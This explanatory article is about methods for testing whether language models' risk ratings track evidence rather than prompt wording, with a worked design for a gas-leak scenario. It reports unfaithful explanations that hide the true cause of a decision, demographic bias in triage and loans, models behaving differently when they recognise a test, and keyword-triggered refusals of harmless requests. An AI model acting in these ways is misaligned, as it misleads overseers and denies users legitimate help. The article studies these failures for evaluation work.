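| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
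| Qwen: strong push towards the pattern for detected hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strong push is the best causal evidence here. There was no random push of the same strength, but at half the strength, a random push corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, while the targeted push corrected 10 more than it lost. The direction of the push therefore seems to affect the answer. But these counts cover only hazardous messages, so the push may have made the model more alarmist about all messages.

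It is unclear whether any of this applies to larger models. The effect of the letter instruction reversed between two sizes of Gemma, and outside researchers can't read the activations of commercial models such as GPT-5.2. Many current models also reason at length before they choose a letter, so the choice no longer comes right after the end of the prompt.

### Checking a written reason

Any model can give written reasons for a rating, but they may not match what caused it. In the hospitalisation audit, for example, models gave individual facts numerical weights that nobody verified. Researchers test a reason by changing one fact, then checking whether the rating changes and whether the explanation mentions that fact.

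In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. In one example, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It attributed the rejection to the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and the approval to creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between the two versions.

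The 12.4% figure may understate how often Claude cites religion when religion caused the flip. The researchers ran each version only once, so some flips could be random variation between runs, and an explanation is right to omit religion if religion didn't cause the flip. Suppose 10% of pairs flipped, 6.85% in favour of the minority religion and 3.15% against. If the flips against were random, and an equal number in favour were too, religion caused only the remaining 3.7%, or 37% of all flips. Claude could then have cited religion in a third of the flips that religion caused, and the overall figure would still be 12.4%.

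The study also can't show how often explanations omit causes in general, because it reports only influences that a model cited in at most 30% of flips. Models differed widely in how much they mentioned. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, and GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. A mention isn't necessarily an accurate account, though, because Grok sometimes called demographic details irrelevant to the loan and the scoring counted these dismissals as mentions.

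*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models that chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text by 30 percentage points on factual explanations, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. In both cases, the model's reasons never mentioned the dates.

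A date can be a fair reason to doubt a factual explanation, but a judge that uses the date should mention it in its stated reason. It needn't mention the date in replies the date didn't affect, so the right mention rate is below 100%. Gemma 3 27B mentioned dates in 46% of its replies about factual texts, where its choices shifted by 37 points, so its stated reasons may have been fairly complete. On creative writing, its choices shifted by 31 points, but it never mentioned the dates.

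Whether a model mentions a fact that influenced it may also depend on how the fact reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested hints about a user's preferences in 15 open-weight models. The models more often followed a hint without mentioning it when it came from a tool than when the user stated it. A hospital record that a model retrieves might similarly influence a rating without appearing in the explanation, though nobody tested medical facts this way.

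### Facts that a reason cites but the answer may not need

Researchers can also test a model's explanation by removing the facts it cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

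An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored a concept. The remaining facts may have been enough to support the same answer, and a multiple-choice letter doesn't show whether the model became less confident. Random variation between repeated runs also makes some concepts look necessary when they aren't. When the researchers repeated unedited questions ten times, the models' answers were only 73% to 96% consistent.

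Random variation in the models' answers could also explain the study's most surprising results. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less when a model's answers were consistent or correct, and they warn that consistency may reflect a stable shortcut. However, a model that often changes its answer at random will also often change it after a cited concept is deleted. If the models were less consistent on questions they got wrong, as they may have been, their wrong answers would seem to depend more on the cited concepts than their correct ones.

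Other work tests the models' written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that in most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, under 18% of the written steps were necessary to the answer. The share was much higher in some models trained specifically to reason. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models that gave opposite answers to the same question usually wrote very similar reasoning both times.

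Reading a model's activations doesn't yet solve this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt, and found that interpretability tools did not improve the explanations for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on.

### The probabilities behind a stated score

Just before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score on the scale. Suppose it gives a case a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 2, and gives a worse version a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 4. If the model states the most probable score, both cases get a 3. The probability-weighted averages, 2.55 and 3.45, show that the model responded to the difference between the cases even though its stated scores are the same. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent scores.

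The studies that compare the two kinds of score rate the quality of texts, not risk. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score the same replies ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even the steadiest models gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. The weighted average avoids this variation because it involves no random draw, but it can still change with the wording of the prompt.

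Stated scores also produced many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better and worse reply in a pair the same score about 42% of the time. Weighted averages generally matched or beat stated scores at picking the better reply. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored texts one at a time without an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%.

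Weighted averages can produce fewer ties without reducing scale compression. If the top score is 5 and a model gives it an 80% chance and 4 a 20% chance, the most probable score is 5 but the weighted average is 4.8. The average reaches the end of the scale only when the model is certain, so it can make extreme cases look more moderate. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) found that a model without extra training predicted another model's scores less well at the extremes than in the middle, though training on a balanced range of scores largely fixed this. It is unknown whether weighted averages would reduce the errors on the worst clock drawings.

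Reasoning before scoring removes much of the extra information in a model's probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on a nine-point scale fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 when it wrote an explanation first. The narrower spread reflects one explanation, and another run might lead to a different score, so it doesn't mean the rating is more reliable.

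This limits the method on the strongest current models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. Even when 29 open-weight models were told to show no working, about a third of their answers were long. To estimate the distribution of scores for a model that always reasons, a tester has to send the same prompt many times and count how often each score appears.

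## Tests on real records and on products in use

Most of the triage experiments above used vignettes written for the test. A vignette usually contains the facts needed to choose a rating and little else, while a real record can be incomplete, out of date or full of matters unrelated to the current visit. A vignette also has no later outcome to check the rating against, so the tester has to rely on a panel's opinion. The patient can't answer a model's questions. A vignette sent through a developer interface also bypasses the instructions and filters that a company adds to its app.

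Real records have the untidy details and outcomes that invented cases lack, and tests of finished products include the products' hidden instructions. In the studies below, the model still can't ask for more information.

### Emergency patients with known outcomes

Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested three open-source models on real emergency department records, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). They took the records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts, and paired patients who looked about equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. The models had to predict which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and decide whom to prioritise. Given only neutral clinical information, all three chose the right patient well over half the time.

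The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who got worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The results varied a lot by model, but the frequent-visitor label had some harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

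Stigmatising descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This difference is better evidence than the 9.4%, because repeat noise can turn a choice away from the right patient under either description. But UT Southwestern's examples change the facts as well as the tone. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" became "17 visits in the past 12 months", which doesn't mention any condition. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" became "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is probably in more medical danger, so that description should, if anything, raise the patient's priority. If it lowers the priority, the model has failed an order test, which is worse than being sensitive to tone.

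### What an outcome can settle

A known outcome is stronger evidence than a reference label because the label can share the model's prejudice. If doctors take patients who visit often less seriously, a panel of doctors may label such a patient's case less urgent than it is, and a model that does the same will be scored as correct. Whether the patient later deteriorated doesn't depend on the panel's opinion.

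An outcome is still a poor guide to whether any single rating was right, because luck plays a part. Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of getting worse and another has a 20% chance. If exactly one of them gets worse, the chance that it is the first patient is only 63% (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, against 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Even a model that rated both risks perfectly would be marked wrong in 37% of such pairs. Treatment also affects outcomes. A patient may have stayed well because staff saw the danger and acted quickly, and the test would then mark a model wrong for rating that patient as the one at higher risk.

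The added detail causes a more serious problem, because the recorded outcome belongs to the original patient and nobody knows what would have happened to an otherwise identical patient with 17 recent visits. Suppose that, among patients who look equally sick, 10% of ordinary visitors get worse but only 5% of frequent visitors do. A good model should then give frequent visitors somewhat lower priority. If the tester adds the label only to patients who got worse, this correct adjustment looks like harm. To tell whether the models give the label too much weight, a tester would need to know how often real frequent visitors get worse compared with other patients who look equally sick.

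The experiment also measured choices between two patients instead of ratings. A model can put one patient ahead of another while rating both as emergencies, and real waiting rooms have more than two patients.

### Loans, repayments and flagged posts

A study of mortgages did check whether the changed detail predicts the outcome. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) varied the applicant's race and credit score in real US loan applications, then asked models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. With GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all now old, showed similar patterns.

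The gap was larger for riskier applicants. Approval rates differed by 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones. Some of this increase could arise because approval rates can't exceed 100%, so two groups that are both almost always approved can't differ by much. But interest rates have no such ceiling, and the gap there also grew, from 0.35 to 0.47 percentage points. A tester who used only applicants with good credit would have underestimated the gap.

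Bowen and colleagues then tested the model on loans whose repayment history they knew. When the prompt left out the borrower's race, the model's suggested interest rates predicted late payment even after adjusting for the rate the real lender had charged, so they contained useful information about risk. Black and white borrowers paid late similarly often, but the model suggested substantially higher interest rates for Black borrowers when the prompt included their race. The higher rates are therefore hard to justify as a response to evidence. The records cover only approved loans, though, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

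Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and reduced the average gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction also reduced the effect of gain and loss wording, but didn't fully remove it.

Researchers can also test ratings against repayment records, without perturbing the inputs. In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Jev, the commercial model from the priority-rule experiment, assess real loans from Home Credit and Lending Club. Ordinary code first computed warning signs such as late instalments, and Jev then judged the whole case. Jev ranked borrowers at least as well as statistical models trained on about 1,000 customers with known outcomes.

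Yang and colleagues also report that Jev ranked a high-risk bank customer above a low-risk one 92.3% of the time in a test on money laundering. This figure is much less informative because the customers were synthetic and the labels were Scotiabank's own risk ratings. The test therefore measured agreement with the bank, not success at finding launderers. Neither test shows whether Jev's probabilities are accurate. The researchers multiply the probability that the customer is high-risk by the probability that the customer's occupation is high-risk, and use the product only for ranking. This score may count the occupation twice, because the occupation is also part of the input when Jev rates the customer.

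In content moderation, a high share of unchanged decisions can be misleading because most posts are harmless. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared decisions on random posts as the policy in the prompt became more detailed. The decision to flag a post or leave it alone stayed the same for 95% of posts with one model and 96% with another. If a model flags 4 posts in 100 and then drops 2 flags, 98% of its decisions stay the same but half of its flags disappear. Some changes are desirable, since a more detailed policy gives the model new information about what to flag.

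### The same chatbot through two routes

A product can respond differently from the model inside it, as Cantor and colleagues found when they compared chatbots' public websites with their developer interfaces. In February and March 2026, they sent each of their 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times through the website and 100 times through the developer interface. The websites were more cautious on average, but results differed greatly among the chatbots. The table gives the share of direct answers across all 30 questions.

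| Chatbot | Developer interface | Public website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 87% | 69% |
| Grok | 82% | 47% |
| Llama | 80% | 56% |
| Gemini | 71% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | 67% | 63% |

Grok ranked second in the number of direct answers it gave through the developer interface, but last on its website. Gemini ranked fourth through the developer interface and first on its website. A tester looking for the most cautious chatbot would therefore choose a different one depending on whether they used the developer interface or the websites.

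The extra caution wasn't always an improvement. Two of the questions ask for advice for someone having suicidal thoughts, and a direct answer is appropriate. Grok gave one in all 200 attempts through the developer interface but in none of 200 on its website. Cantor and colleagues count a reply that only refers the user to a crisis service as indirect, so Grok's website replies may still have included a phone number, but they gave no other advice. ChatGPT was less cautious on its website for one of the most dangerous questions, about firearms. It answered directly 25 times in 100 there, compared with once in 100 through the developer interface.

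The experiment can't show whether hidden instructions, filters or some other part of a product causes the difference. Anthropic and xAI publish the instructions that their chat websites give to Claude and Grok, but OpenAI and Meta had not published theirs. Apps that other companies build on a developer interface have their own instructions, and Cantor and colleagues expect their behaviour to fall between that of the two routes.

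Hidden instructions can change how a model rates risk as well as how often it answers, so results from one way of accessing a model apply only to that way until someone has tested the other. For instance, the ChatGPT Health results can't show how OpenAI's models rate patients in other products.

### When the provider changes the model

A test result also applies only to the version tested. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave each of 22 OpenAI models the same 45 cases ten times. The cases came from people who described their symptoms online, and the models chose between emergency care, a non-emergency appointment and self-care. Newer models were not more accurate overall, but the direction of their errors changed.

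| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 203 of 450 | 247 | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | 310 of 450 | 96 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 233 of 450 | 216 | 1 |

A service that moved from o4-mini-high to the newer GPT-5.2 would more than double its unnecessary referrals and almost eliminate its under-triage. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each error is relative to the other. The models differ in size and purpose as well as age, so the change can't be attributed to updating alone. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the results provide little evidence about the top of the scale.

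The most thorough experiment on model updates concerns peer review instead of risk. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models rate papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) than with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Between two versions of Gemini, the share dropped 53 points on 60 papers. Random variation between runs can't explain these drops, because rerunning the same version moved at most 5 of about two dozen papers across the line between 2 and 3.

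The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 across 57 papers. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, so the update changed the order somewhat, but it changed the level of the ratings far more. This had a larger effect on verdicts because the models used only a narrow part of the scale. The 20 models in the study gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. When nearly every rating is next to the line between acceptance and rejection, a shift of one step can change the verdict.

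Guo told both Opus versions in the prompt that about 30% of papers are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, but this did not fix the problem either. On the main sample of about two dozen papers, Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 92% and Opus 5.5 to 12%. The versions differed both in the faults they found and in how harshly they scored them. When a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the papers from each version's written criticisms with the scores removed, its acceptance rate was 35 points lower with those from Opus 5.5. An updated triage model could also start listing more danger signs for the same patient, and a hospital that only adjusted its cutoff would miss that change.

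Essay marking gives similar results. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined altered the models' average harshness by more than chance would explain. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

Such a check is most needed for apps, where the model can change while the name on the screen stays the same. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* reports that between April 2024 and March 2025, Gemini's answers changed in seven of 12 scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to medical guidelines and others took them further away. But a chatbot's answers can also differ between two runs on the same day, so these counts are an upper limit on the number of changes caused by updates. Zhang (2026), in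 *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that reviews of mental health research have the same problem when they pool results for "GPT-4", a name that covers several versions with different behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a prompt as a test and answer it differently than it would answer a user. A complete case history followed by four lettered options looks like an exam question. A consistency test can't detect this change in behaviour by itself, because both versions of the case look equally artificial. Real records may look less like a test, but a model may have memorised public ones along with their outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 of the already decided papers, and it accepted all 11. Guo would have expected it to accept about 5 of them.

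## How to design a test that separates evidence from prompt effects

A tester can separate evidence from prompt effects by varying the facts and the wording of a case independently and sending every combination to the model several times. A single scenario, such as a possible gas leak in a flat, is enough for a first run. Five levels of severity, four wordings and two answer formats make 40 prompts, and sending each prompt ten times makes 400 calls. The model should rate the probability that gas is escaping, because an urgency rating could stay at its maximum for most of the cases.

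### Writing the cases

Each severity step makes one fact worse and leaves the others unchanged, so the order of severity is clear without weighing one fact against another.

| Step | Smell in the kitchen | Natural-gas detector | Pipe behind the cooker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (mild) | None | Silent | Silent |
| 2 | Faint | Silent | Silent |
| 3 (mixed) | Strong | Silent | Silent |
| 4 | Strong | Sounding | Silent |
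| 5 (extreme) | Strong | Sounding | Hissing |

Every prompt opens with "A tenant is answering a letting agent's standard questions about a flat with a gas cooker" and ends with "How likely is it that gas is escaping in the flat, from 0 (impossible) to 100 (certain)?" In the plain wording, the tenant's answers at three of the steps are:

- Mild: "There is no smell of gas in the kitchen. The natural-gas detector, which I tested this morning, is silent. The pipe behind the cooker is silent."
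- Mixed: "There is a strong smell of gas in the kitchen. The natural-gas detector, which I tested this morning, is silent. The pipe behind the cooker is silent."
- Extreme: "There is a strong smell of gas in the kitchen. The natural-gas detector, which I tested this morning, is sounding. The pipe behind the cooker is hissing."

The standard questions give the tenant a reason to mention gas even when there is no smell of it. Without them, "no smell of gas" might suggest that something had made the tenant check.

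Wording A is the plain text. Wording B replaces "detector" with "sensor", and wording C puts the same facts in everyday language ("The kitchen smells strongly of gas, but the detector isn't making a sound"). Wording D replaces "detector" with "leak alarm". This adds two words that suggest danger but doesn't change the device or what it is doing.

The main comparison is between D and B, because both replace the same word and only D's replacement is alarming. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* why a test needs a neutral edit like B. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not evidence of a gender effect. The neutral edit should be about as large as the edit of interest. In one of their tests, a small Llama model changed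 6% of its answers about home care when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when the paraphrase altered 60%.

The model answers in two formats, either with the number alone or with a one-sentence reason followed by the number. Both use the same scale, so the tester doesn't have to convert letters into numbers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends treating answer format as a separate factor rather than as another wording, because a new format can change what the rating measures.

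### Before the first run

The tester should write down the expected results before seeing any ratings:

- The rating must not fall from one step to the next when wording and format stay the same.
- Step 5 must score at least 50 points above step 1, which rules out a model that gives every flat the same number.
- Wordings B and D must differ by less than 5 points on average.
- Step 1 must not score higher than the same message without the sentence about smell.

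The limits of 50 and 5 points are judgement calls. Setting them in advance stops the tester from choosing limits that the model happens to meet.

Next, two people who know about gas safety should review the 20 texts without seeing the model's ratings. They check whether the four wordings of each step state the same facts, and they sort the five steps by danger without knowing the intended order. A reviewer might notice that "gas detector" could mean a carbon monoxide detector, while "gas leak alarm" couldn't. Writing "natural-gas" in every version fixes this.

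Larger tests often use models to check rewrites. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two models independently judged 285 rewritten prompts, and the researchers dropped a rewrite if either model rejected it on any criterion. They also read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes in meaning. If a test has only 20 texts, people can read all of them.

Where the checkers' order differs from the intended one, the test should use the checkers' order. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies a similar rule to altered maths problems, labelling each by how much the text actually changed rather than how much change the researcher requested. The amount of changed text is a poor guide to danger, though, because replacing the single word "silent" with "sounding" can change most of the risk.

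### The "no smell of gas" control

Step 1 contains the alarming phrase "smell of gas" but negates it. To use it as a control, the tester also needs a version of step 1 without the sentence about smell. A model that accounts for the negation should rate the flat with no smell as no riskier than the flat whose smell is unknown, while a model that reacts to the phrase alone will rate the flat with no smell as riskier. Running the shorter message in all four wordings and both formats adds 80 calls.

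Some evidence suggests that models may mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that eight models had answered correctly, asking, for example, what is not the capital of Spain. The models repeated their original answer, such as "Madrid", in 37–71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Repeats were more common when a model had been more confident in its original answer. But these are odd questions with many acceptable answers, while "no smell of gas" is an ordinary phrase, so models may handle it much better.

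Training can also make a particular word trigger refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests and added an explicit refusal only to the 51 or so that contained a chosen keyword. The models then complied less often with harmless requests containing that word, but treated other requests almost the same as before.

If a test uses only one form of negation, a model's failure may depend on that phrase. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), which tests models on chest X-rays, checks for this by replacing "No X" with four alternatives, including "Absence of X" and "No evidence of X". In the gas test, wording C can use "I can't smell any gas", and the tester can add other forms if the model fails.

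### Measuring the noise

The tester should begin by sending the mixed case in the plain wording ten times, each time in a new conversation. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation is about 1.6 for the average of ten ratings and about 2.2 for the difference between two such averages. A 5-point wording effect would then be just detectable with a single pair of prompts. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 15, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 6.7, and the tester needs more repeats.

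Calling a model once per prompt can mislead even when the answer is a simple decision. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models 20 times each, at several temperatures. In a simulation based on the replies, a single reply matched the majority of the 20 for 92.4% of requests. Three replies matched it for 95%, and ten for 97.8%.

The tester should keep the temperature at the setting users will get. Setting it to zero can hide how uncertain the model is between two ratings, and it doesn't remove the effect of wording. The tester should also send the remaining prompts in random order and record the model version, so that a mid-run update can't affect only one wording.

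### The model in symbols

Each rating y can be written as a sum:

y = μ + S + W + F + SW + SF + WF + SWF + ε

Here μ is the average of all the ratings. S is the amount that a severity step adds to or subtracts from that average, and W and F are the corresponding amounts for a wording and a format. The paired letters are interactions, so SW is the effect of combining a particular step and wording, beyond their separate effects. SWF is the effect of a particular combination of all three that the single and paired terms don't explain, and ε is the random variation between repeated ratings of the same prompt.

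Because every combination has ten ratings, a tester can estimate each term with averages in a spreadsheet. For example, S for step 3 is the average of the 80 ratings at step 3 minus the average of all 400 ratings. Dividing the variance of each term by the total variance gives that term's share of the variation.

The table applies the model to two hypothetical raters with invented numbers. The first follows the evidence, except that the words "leak alarm" multiply its odds by 1.5. The second starts at 10 and adds 40 points if the message mentions a smell of gas, even to say there isn't one. It adds another 30 points for "leak" and 10 for "hissing". For both raters, asking for a reason before the rating raises the rating by 2 points, and repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 5.

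| Measure (invented numbers) | Follows the evidence | Follows trigger words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings at steps 1 to 5, wordings A, B and C | 2, 8, 20, 85, 96 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 60 |
| Ratings at steps 1 to 5, wording D | 3, 12, 27, 89, 97 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 90 |
| Share of variation due to severity | 98% | 8% |
| Share of variation due to wording | 0.1% | 80% |
| Order violations between neighbouring steps | 0 of 32 | about 12 of 32 |
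| Average shift from wording B to wording D | +3.4 points | +30 points |
| Effect of adding "no smell of gas" | −2 points | +40 points |

For the trigger-word rater, the variance is 16 for severity, 169 for wording, 1 for format and 25 for noise, so severity's share is 16 out of 211, or 8%. This share depends on which cases the tester chose. For any rater that follows the evidence, severity's share would be smaller in a test with only steps 2 and 3. The share is therefore a fair way to compare models on the same texts but unreliable for comparing different tests.

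An order violation occurs when the worse of two neighbouring steps has the lower ten-run average. There are 32 such comparisons (4 pairs of steps × 4 wordings × 2 formats). In 24 of them, the trigger-word rater's true ratings are equal, so noise makes the worse case score lower about half the time. In the other 8, its rating rises because of the word "hissing". A violation rate of 38% is much worse than it may sound, because a rater that ignored the text completely would fail about half the comparisons.

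### Does wording matter more in the mixed case?

The words "leak alarm" multiply the evidence-following rater's odds by 1.5 at every step. The rater looks most sensitive to wording in the mixed case, where the words add 7 points, compared with only 1 at steps 1 and 5, because probabilities have less room to move near 0 and 100.

To check for this, the tester can convert the ratings to odds before comparing steps, replacing any 0 with 0.5 and any 100 with 99.5 to keep the odds usable. If the wording also multiplies the odds by more at step 3, its effect really is stronger there. Either way, the 7 points can matter, for instance if an agent sends an engineer whenever the rating passes 25.

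Step 3 is also the only step with strongly conflicting evidence, so a stronger wording effect there might be due more to its rating than to the conflict. To separate the two explanations, the test needs an extra case that gets about the same rating as the mixed case but has only mild evidence of a leak and nothing reassuring. A faint smell in a flat with no detector is one example. If wording affects the mixed case more than this one, the conflict is the more likely reason. The extra case requires another 80 calls.

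### Statistical traps

All 400 calls are about one flat. With 100 ratings for each wording and a standard deviation of 5, the shift from B to D has a standard error of only 0.7 points, so the evidence-following rater's 3.4-point shift looks firmly established for that flat. But if the shift varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, one scenario gives little information about the average shift, however many times the tester repeats it. Testing 20 scenarios would reduce the standard error of that average to about 2.2 points. Once the tester knows how noisy the ratings are, extra calls are more useful on new scenarios.

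Messing found the same kind of mistake in evaluations that use models as judges. Standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones in both applications studied. Adding test items made the problem worse because it narrowed the stated margin of error without reducing the error from the judge or prompt.

Averaging absolute differences can also make random variation look like a wording effect, as in the hospitalisation audit. With ten repeats of each wording and a standard deviation of 5, this method gives an average effect of about 1.8 points even if wording has no effect on the model. Signed differences would average out to zero. They can also reveal effects that a count of changed answers misses. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in professional biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B's log-odds of choosing "professor" over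 "nurse" fell by about 0.5, but gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

Signed averages can also miss effects that change direction between scenarios. If "leak alarm" adds 10 points in half the scenarios and subtracts 10 in the other half, the average shift is zero. The SW term, or the spread of the shifts between scenarios, would still show the effect.

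A non-significant result doesn't prove that wording has no effect. If 20 scenarios give an average shift of 3 points with a standard error of 2.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 8. The data are compatible with no shift and with one well above the 5-point limit. The tester can conclude that the effect is small enough to ignore only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5.

Finally, a test with many comparisons will produce some false positives. Four wordings form six pairs, and comparing each pair at five steps in two formats gives 60 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.0008. The lower threshold makes real effects harder to detect, so it is better to name one main comparison in advance (here, D against B) and treat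 the others as leads for a later test.

These choices can change a study's conclusion. Gourabathina and colleagues reported that two Llama models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style in the MedPerturb cases. Yang and colleagues reanalysed those cases, comparing each edit with a paraphrase of similar length and correcting for multiple comparisons within each group of 12. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. In a separate analysis, 14 of 24 effects exceeded repeat noise, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. A test therefore needs a neutral rewording as well as a measure of repeat noise.

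The reanalysis used only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning, which would make a real effect of gender or style harder to detect. The researchers warn against treating the result as proof of no effect.

### False alarms

Even a statistically solid violation can come from a mistake in the test. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) is the largest study of this problem. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, turned 36 of them into automatic tests and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old. The tasks included answering questions and judging sentiment, but not rating risk. The average rate of reported violations was 18%, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

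The researchers then read 967 of the reported violations. About 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms. They had drawn equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 38% doesn't show what share of all the reported violations were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software behind the study, reports that the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

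The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the text too much or too little. In one test, the answer should stay the same after a misspelling is added, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers. For example, the software sometimes treated two replies as different when both meant "unknown". Numerical ratings avoid this second problem if the tester allows for the measured noise when deciding whether two numbers differ.

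Repeating a failed test doesn't reliably show whether it was a false alarm. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test ten times in all. Among the violations they had read, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad rewrites. These false alarms can recur because every run uses the same bad rewrite, while a real fault may appear only sometimes. To tell them apart, someone has to read the two texts, ideally without knowing which got the higher rating.

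The tests also missed many errors. In about 27% of them, the model's answers satisfied the relation even though its original answer was wrong.

Terragni suggests that developers start with five to ten relations suited to their system and rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes. If the texts stay the same, many of the false alarms will recur in each run, so a sudden rise in violations is still informative even when false alarms inflate the rate.

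### Remedies and their costs

A developer can reduce wording effects by sending each case in several wordings and averaging the ratings. Four wordings require four times as many calls. The average doesn't depend on which wording the user chose, but it keeps any error that the wordings share. For example, the trigger-word rater would give the flat with no smell of gas an average of 57.5.

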